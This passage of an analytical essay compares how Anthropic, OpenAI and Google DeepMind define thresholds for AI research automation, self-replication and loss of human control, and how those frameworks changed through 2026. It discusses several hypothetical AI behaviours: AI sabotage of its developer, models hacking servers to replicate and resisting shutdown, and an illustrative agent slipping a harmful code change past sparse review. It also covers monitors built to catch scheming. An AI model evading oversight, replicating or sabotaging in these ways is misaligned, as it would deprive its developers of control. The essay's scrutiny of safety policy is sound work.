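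Version 2.0 also dropped the fixed tests, because tests written in advance might miss new risks or signal danger too early. Anthropic instead had to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Critics objected that the company had replaced a number with a description, which it could reinterpret as models improved and commercial pressure grew. This is a fair worry, but whoever chose the tasks for the old tests could also make 50% easy or hard to reach.

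### Two levels of research automation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split one Version 2.0 threshold into separate thresholds for doing a junior researcher's job and for doubling the pace of AI progress. A model that reached the first would be useful and somewhat risky. Anthropic required stricter security for the second because faster progress could lead models to reach every other threshold sooner.

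Effective scaling, the quantity in AI R&D-5, is growth in the computing power used for training, with better methods counted as extra computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) estimates that computing power grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024. Better algorithms added another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added another factor of 3, for a total of about 35 a year. Over two years, that is a factor of about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Growth of that size in a single year would cross the AI R&D-5 threshold.

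The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. Had Anthropic guessed 2, the threshold would have been about 550, a difference of less than three months of progress at a growth rate of 35 times a year. A more serious weakness was that the calculation ignored what caused the growth. Under a literal reading, a company could have crossed the threshold by buying far more processors, with no help from AI.

AI R&D-4 had a different problem. ASL-3 security is largely a defence against theft, but when Anthropic amended its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the threat at this level was mainly AI systems sabotaging the company from within and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. The safeguard that mattered was therefore the written case about misaligned models, which Anthropic would have to produce only after deciding that a model could replace a junior researcher.

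### Ruling out the lower level

Anthropic could at first rule out both levels by showing that a model had not reached the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Once models could do tasks of that length, Anthropic had to judge directly whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. No short test can determine this, because an entry-level researcher works for months on problems that change, learns from colleagues and notices when a project has gone wrong.

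In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4. It also warned, as it had in the system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and that doing so "requires assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The main evidence for Opus 4.6 was the 16-person staff survey that METR criticised.

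Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it did much of what crossing would have required anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with its determination. It had also activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. Wrongly placing Opus 4.6 below the threshold would therefore have changed little in practice. This was prudent, but it also meant that the threshold no longer had much effect on what Anthropic did.

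### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models had clearly approached some of them, but the tests could not establish whether the models had crossed them. Anthropic had added safeguards in such cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. It also thought one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, and it saw little support for regulation in Washington. It had considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

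Version 3.0 instead separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this structure. At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious security projects;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
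- assess its models' behaviour systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress in risk reports, subject to external review.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved a version of the fourth aim, for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, in October 2026, almost three months early.

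The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that no thief, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, even the chief executive, could misuse its models. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over every competitor or if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safety measures. Neither condition covers a close race with one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused in such a race, the careless ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That may be true, but the policy keeps very little of the if-then promise that made thresholds attractive. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as version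 3.1 made explicit, but it is not obliged to.

The third version of the policy also has a separate threshold for sabotage. In version 3.4, it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A model can therefore reach this threshold because of where its developer uses it, whereas the earlier autonomy thresholds depended only on ability.

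Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this as the first of its autonomy threats and responds with an argument made up of eight claims. One claim, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others are about propensity, such as the claim that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Outsiders can dispute this kind of argument claim by claim, which they could not do with a staff survey, but they still depend on Anthropic for most of the evidence.

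### Twice the progress

After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out that its phrase about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement.

If the threshold measured productivity, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March would already have put the company well over it. Anthropic's claim that it had always meant progress is believable because AI R&D-5 had also measured progress, though the timing may look convenient. Anthropic described the update as a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition in the policy's changelog.

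Version 3.4, which was still in force in mid-November, has two routes to the threshold. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also crosses it if all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the quickest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
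- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly growth factor. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would bring a factor of about 81.

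The second condition fixes the flaw in AI R&D-5, since buying processors no longer counts. Anthropic added the third to address another case. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, but AI keeps it where it was. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, without any visible acceleration. Anthropic decided that this should not meet the threshold, because progress might continue at the same speed.

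That is reasonable if the only fear is runaway growth. But half of such a company's progress would come from AI, and its staff could lose track of what the agents were doing as easily as staff at a company whose progress was speeding up. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The replacement route is also much more demanding than AI R&D-4 was. The lower level rose from doing one junior researcher's job in 2025 to doing the work of the entire research staff by July 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder requirements, might be sensible, but version 3.4 includes none.

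### A pace of 1.97

The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. According to Zinner, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

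In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does at each of several levels of independence. At AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic estimated that 26% of the research was done at this level in August, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings, so the figure may be too high if Claude overrates its own contribution. The index measures the share of work automated, not the pace of progress.

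METR's November assessment measured progress more directly, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate depended on which models it covered. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, and a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. The figure reached 1.9 only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

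In the same assessment, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. This is roughly consistent with the 1.9 figure, because under the square-root model described earlier, doubling the pace of progress takes about 11 times the research labour. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the 12 comes from interviews and informal Slack polls and covers only the latest part of the period.

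Neither an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 nor an estimate of 1.97 can show whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic had replaced its threshold based on junior researchers with one based on the pace of progress, partly because the earlier judgements were too subjective, but the new threshold led to the same problem within months.

### Crossing the line by forecast

Anthropic's next two documents appeared to contradict each other. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff and that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The prospectus, dated 10 November, states that Anthropic had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

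Zinner, who credits an AI bot as co-author, points out that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the company. The difference also suggests that the threshold no longer suits a system card. A pace of progress is a property of a company and several generations of its models, so it is unclear what it would mean for Mythos 5.2 alone to reach the threshold.

The policy lets Anthropic make a determination based on forecasts, since the condition is that it "observe or expect" a doubling. This is sensible, because confirmation can come late. In its first prospectus, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in the next version it added that this had already happened.

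Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than test scores. The prospectus does not name the models expected to produce the predicted speed-up, or give its size or date. Zinner notes that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could not include forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that withholding this information made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy.

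Others objected to the pursuit of recursive self-improvement itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarises a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement was the company's competitive advantage.

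In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

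Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The threshold does not appear to have caused the delay, because the article reports that the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month on 26 October, two weeks before Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. The article also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can confirm the new one.

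Another measure in the essay relates more directly to the threshold. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

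## OpenAI: one autonomy category divided into three

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four kinds of risk. One of them, "model autonomy", covered replication, adaptation and AI research. OpenAI reasoned that autonomy would let people run large-scale misuse that could adapt and evade attempts to stop it, and that a model would need autonomy to steal its own weights, improve itself or gather resources.

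The category had four levels, and the rules applied to a model's level with its safeguards in place:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "take discrete actions if explicitly instructed to do so" | Deploy it |
| Medium | Complete varied chains of actions and acquire resources, such as by renting a server or finishing a freelance job; or write code to a clear specification in a small practice project | Deploy it |
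| High | Do "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
| Critical | "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction; or steal its own weights; or "conduct AI research fully autonomously" | Neither |

These levels measured different abilities. Medium included acquiring resources, High covered only machine-learning research, and replication first appeared at Critical. A model that was getting better at surviving on its own would therefore have skipped High. It would have moved from Medium, where it could finish a freelance job and still be deployed, to Critical, where it could earn enough to keep itself running and even further development was ruled out.

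Two of the routes to Critical were also loosely defined. A model qualified if it could steal its own weights "under current prevailing security", so OpenAI could lower a model's level by improving security. For autonomous research, OpenAI gave the example of finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency, but didn't specify the size of the training run. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 exceeded that gain by making a small training program in an Anthropic test about three times faster, though OpenAI presumably had much larger training runs in mind.

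OpenAI called the levels speculative. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), welcomed the framework but argued that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. The High threshold for autonomy matters because OpenAI could sell any model below it, including one that fell just short of doing the company's own research engineering.

### The 2025 division

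Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced model autonomy with three separate capabilities:

- **AI self-improvement** is the ability to "accelerate AI research, including to increase the system's own capability".
- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack, with no person directing it. This includes manipulating people where the plan requires it.
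- **ARA** is the ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", obtain what it needs to keep running and expand, and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It counts whether the model acts on instructions or on its own initiative.

Self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI tests for tracked capabilities before deployment and sets thresholds that require safeguards. Long-range autonomy and ARA became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in its actual work.

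Long-range autonomy still affects the safeguards for other capabilities. OpenAI's listed response to it is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model causing harm on its own account, when a model is High or Critical in a tracked category. The report can cite tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model could not carry out the harm alone. Critics later accused OpenAI of breaking its rules on misalignment safeguards. For ARA, the only listed response is to make it a tracked category.

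Replication therefore triggers a much weaker response than it once did. In 2023, OpenAI would have stopped developing a model that could survive and replicate by itself, whereas under version 2 it would start tracking the ability. Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier.

### ARA and the five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The framework does not go through them for ARA, but the evidence from RepliBench, Palisade and METR allows a rough attempt:

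| Criterion | What it requires | Does ARA meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Partly. Palisade's agents spread from server to server, but the path from there to severe harm is much less clear |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | No. The existing tests measure separate steps or short chains, not long survival against people trying to remove the copies |
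| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, because of how OpenAI defines ARA |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021 | Yes. Worms could already copy themselves, but they could not earn a living or change strategy |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly repair | Unknown. It depends on whether defenders could find every copy |

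It is doubtful that self-replication could cause severe harm by OpenAI's standard, because OpenAI counts only harm that a system does "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". Palisade's agents hacked every server they used, which is strictly a cybersecurity capability. Without hacking, the remaining harm would come mostly from fraud and other ordinary crime. If the damage equals the amount stolen, a population of copies stealing $100 million a year would need 2,000 years to do $200 billion of damage. A far larger population could do it sooner, but banks and police would have noticed by then.

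OpenAI does not apply this exclusion to self-improvement. Faster research causes harm only indirectly, by bringing hacking or weapons abilities sooner or by producing systems that people lose control of. If OpenAI had excluded harm through other tracked capabilities here, self-improvement would also have had trouble meeting the severity criterion.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the split. First, it considered a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities to be a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The tests for this risk also differed from those for the other two capabilities. Second, the threat models for long-range autonomy and ARA were not yet mature enough for tracking. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post announcing the change, describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

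The first reason is a good one, since a model could be excellent at research engineering and very bad at hiding from a bank. Long-range autonomy also makes more sense as a condition that worsens other dangers than as a separate danger, because OpenAI defines it by reference to them. The second reason is a fair description of ARA, but it means that a danger can stay untracked because nobody has built a good test for it, and the lack of a good test is not evidence that the danger is small.

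### An assistant for every researcher

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold depends on the company's output, so testing the model alone can't show whether it has been reached. If each assistant added as much as another researcher, OpenAI's research labour would double, and progress would be about 1.4 times as fast under the square-root model used earlier.

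OpenAI's survey gives a rough idea of how close coding agents are to the threshold. The median researcher would trade 40% of their team for three months of the best agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth at least ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a colleague to each person. That would meet the threshold if an average colleague is worth one and a half mid-career engineers.

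On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the intern is a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set this goal in October 2025, along with the goal of building a full automated researcher by March 2028.

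The intern is a research goal, not a level in the Preparedness Framework, and a model that reached it would not necessarily be High. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer. The intern is also defined by the tasks the system can do, whereas High depends on how much more researchers achieve. eWeek similarly notes that OpenAI's figures measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

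A researcher can, however, run many copies of an intern-level model at once, and together they might be worth more than one experienced assistant. The Information reports that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is one employee's opinion of his employer's product, and it compares the model with an intern, not an experienced assistant.

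A High rating in self-improvement might not change much. The only safeguard version 2 lists for it is a set of security controls that also apply at the High level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Astra model is already above that level. Under the 2023 version, a model that remained High in autonomy could not be deployed.

### Five times the pace

OpenAI sets the Critical threshold at fully automated AI research and gives two ways to recognise it. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

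If "several months" means six, the lagging indicator would trigger the rule to halt further development only after 26 weeks at five times the 2024 pace, which is equivalent to two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would by then have built six new generations of models and be halfway through the seventh. If "several" means three months, the figures are 15 months of progress and three generations.

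A company could also make four years of progress in one year, at four times the 2024 pace, without ever meeting the lagging indicator, which requires a fivefold pace. Under the square-root model, a fivefold pace takes 25 times the research labour. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, far below five.

OpenAI has no threshold between giving every researcher an assistant and fully automating research. Research that moves two to four times as fast as before therefore falls under High, where the listed safeguard is better security. This seems to me the weakest part of the framework, because a company's safeguards could fall years behind its models well before its research moved five times as fast.

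The leading indicator should give an earlier warning, and OpenAI also promises extra safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical. But OpenAI names no test for a superhuman research scientist, and the leading indicator may not come first. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, agents could greatly speed up research by doing ordinary engineering very fast, while their scientific judgement stayed below that of good researchers.

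OpenAI says it has not reached this point. "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today," it wrote in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This is consistent with METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not indicate how far research has sped up with people still involved.

Even at Critical, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its standard for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The first example is in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model in that category and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it.

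### The unfinished rewrite

Two weeks before that rating, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dates from 2023. The announcement followed a test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

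OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by the end of November 2026, and it was still using the existing thresholds when it rated Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new practices, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. These change how OpenAI protects its models, but not how it defines dangerous autonomy.

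### Thresholds based on perplexity

Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of threshold in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

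Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. The model works through the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

A lower number means better predictions. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI does not state which logarithm it uses. If it uses the natural logarithm, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the mathematical model. Between 0.70 and 0.68, it would be about 50%.

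The measure has two advantages over a threshold based on the pace of research. A developer can calculate it for a single model, without waiting several generations for a trend. It also includes progress from any cause, which avoids the question of what caused the progress, the question that made Anthropic's threshold so hard to apply. A perplexity limit would count all of OpenAI's steep improvement in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

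Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. In their post, OpenAI proposes a series of capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations, and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Whether a developer could pass the first threshold would depend on how reliably it can monitor its models. The post contains no numbers. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause in training as a reason for common standards.

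Perplexity has a serious flaw as a measure of autonomy, which Pachocki partly concedes. It reflects pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not what developers add afterwards. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable but does not lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. METR's time horizons doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023, which is roughly 200-fold growth over 1,000 days, and a perplexity limit would have captured hardly any of it.

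Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which its rivals cannot use as a test. Log-perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 90, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.89. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pachocki believes that companies could find comparable measures if they agreed to be open.

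No one knows where the limits should go, either. Pachocki does not know which capabilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody predicted where the earlier ones would appear. Models also cannot get below a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a quarter of the avoidable error, but a fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits would then allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

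Unlike ordinary thresholds, which are based on a threat model, this one is based on the premise that nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. That is a reasonable ground for caution, and some evaluators welcomed the proposal. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many schemes for pacing AI development. Another member of METR's staff thought perplexity limits were much better than limits on computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. But a developer that had reached a perplexity limit could still make its agents more autonomous by training them further on long tasks. Whether the proposal would restrain autonomy therefore depends on the "other evaluations", which OpenAI has not specified.

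## Google DeepMind: from an autonomy level to research automation and stealth

Google published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks. It included a threshold called "Autonomy level 1", which a model reached if it could increase what it was able to do in the world by gaining resources without human help and spending them on keeping more copies of itself running on rented hardware.

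Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is meant to be the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The autonomy level combined self-replication with resource acquisition, much as OpenAI's Critical level for autonomy had in 2023. Read literally, it would have excluded Palisade's agents because they broke into the servers they used instead of renting them.

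Google was concerned because such a model could do harm in many ways, and a shortage of money or computers would not hold it back. Google treated the danger as misuse, with a person directing the model. It mentioned AI systems acting against people only in a list of possible future additions.

Google planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power, counting better methods as additional power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests had to be easy enough for a model to pass them before it came within one such interval of a threshold. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, a rate at which a sixfold increase takes about six months.

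Google DeepMind had already piloted tests of self-proliferation, its name for this ability, on the Gemini 1.0 models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues reported no strong dangerous capabilities in those models but flagged early warning signs.

The framework has since changed three times:

| Version | Self-sustaining copies | Faster AI research | Automated AI research | Undermining human control |
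|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Autonomy level 1 | For example, algorithms improving 3 times as fast | The whole research process, at a fraction of human labour costs | No level |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Removed | For example, AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate | The whole research process, at a competitive cost | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No level | Substantially faster than historical rates | The work of "any team" improving AI at Google, at a comparable cost | The same two levels, as illustrations only |
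| 3.1, April 2026 | No level | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | One tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness |

### Why Google removed the autonomy level

Google removed autonomy level 1 after less than nine months, in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February. It explained in a footnote that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that a model with this ability needed no extra safeguards in deployment and only fairly modest security, the second of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

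The first reason covers only part of the danger. If a criminal steals a model and tells it to earn money and rent servers for its copies, the model is obeying the person in charge of it, so a threshold for undermining human control fits poorly. The case for dropping the level then depends on the second reason, and Google did not describe the threat models behind it. Nine months earlier, Google had written that such a model could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks".

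Google may have been right to change its mind. Anthropic had downgraded replication four months earlier, and OpenAI did so two months after Google. But Google does not explain in the footnote what it had learned in the meantime.

### Instrumental reasoning

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve an aim. Most of it is harmless, as when an agent saves its work because it knows a server is about to restart. It becomes dangerous when the useful steps include evading human oversight. For example, an agent might notice that staff review only one code change in ten, and put a harmful change where they are unlikely to look.

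Version 2.0 set two levels for this, based on a model's situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. A model reached level 1 if it had enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google's planned safeguard was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses.

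A model reached level 2 if Google could not rule out the danger even with such monitoring. Google had no safeguard ready for that level and listed developing one as future work. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added that the company did not expect monitoring to remain sufficient if models became much better at instrumental reasoning.

Google would first try to argue that a model could not substantially undermine human control. If that failed, it would have to show that the monitor could catch the model, using tests in which people deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. A model was at level 2 if neither argument worked. Level 2 therefore depended on the quality of Google's monitor as well as on the model. This is a reasonable way to decide whether Google can safely use a model, but it reveals little about the danger of a stolen copy, which a thief would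 run without the monitor.

Google DeepMind's researchers built tests for the first argument. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the leading models they tried showed concerning levels of either. Phuong and colleagues treat these as rule-out tests, arguing that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

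In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) kept both levels but described them as "illustrative only" and gave no rule for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Google had justified removing the autonomy level partly by pointing to the framework's misalignment section, but that section placed no binding commitments on the company for the next seven months.

Google did address misalignment elsewhere in version 3.0. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that models able to speed up AI research might act without direction, and that developers would probably build them into the process of making and running other AI systems. Google had previously applied its research levels to misuse, in which someone gets hold of a model and builds dangerous successors. It now applied them to misalignment too, and extended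 its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

### The acceleration and automation levels

The wording of the two research levels has stayed the same since version 3.0. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when people have used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, AI progress has become substantially faster than "historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose focus is improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

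The acceleration level requires a real speed-up that the model helped cause. Merely buying more processors would not meet this requirement, though it could have met Anthropic's 2025 threshold. Google no longer gives a figure for the speed-up. Its two earlier figures were closer than they look, because the first applied only to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms account for 1.6 of the 3.8 doublings in AI progress each year. On those estimates, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would make overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the twofold speed-up in version 2.0.

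Leaving out the number lets Google avoid the kind of argument Anthropic had over whether 1.97 counts as 2, but it also makes the level harder to enforce. If Google's progress sped up 1.9 times, the figure METR estimated for Anthropic, Google could reasonably call that either substantial or not yet substantial.

In version 2.0, a model reached the acceleration level if it could be used to speed up research, whereas now it must already have been used that way. Once a model reaches a research level, Google has to review the remaining risk before any "high-risk internal deployment", Google's examples of which include automating AI research. A model would normally reach the acceleration level through that use, so the review could come too late. Google sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to give earlier warning, but they help only if Google can forecast a speed-up before it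 happens.

The automation level concerns what a model can do, so Google could in principle apply it before anyone has used the model for research. The phrase "any team" is ambiguous, since it could mean every team or at least one team. The difference matters because a model might be able to replace a small team that tunes training software long before it could replace the people who decide what to build next. Google probably means every team, since it warns that someone with such a model and enough computing power could reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time.

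Google recommends the third RAND security level for acceleration and the fourth for automation. It does not recommend a higher level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. For automation, it emphasises that the whole industry would have to adopt the fourth level.

These recommendations are flexible. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every leading developer protected such models poorly, Google could do the same and still follow its framework.

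### Google's own progress as evidence

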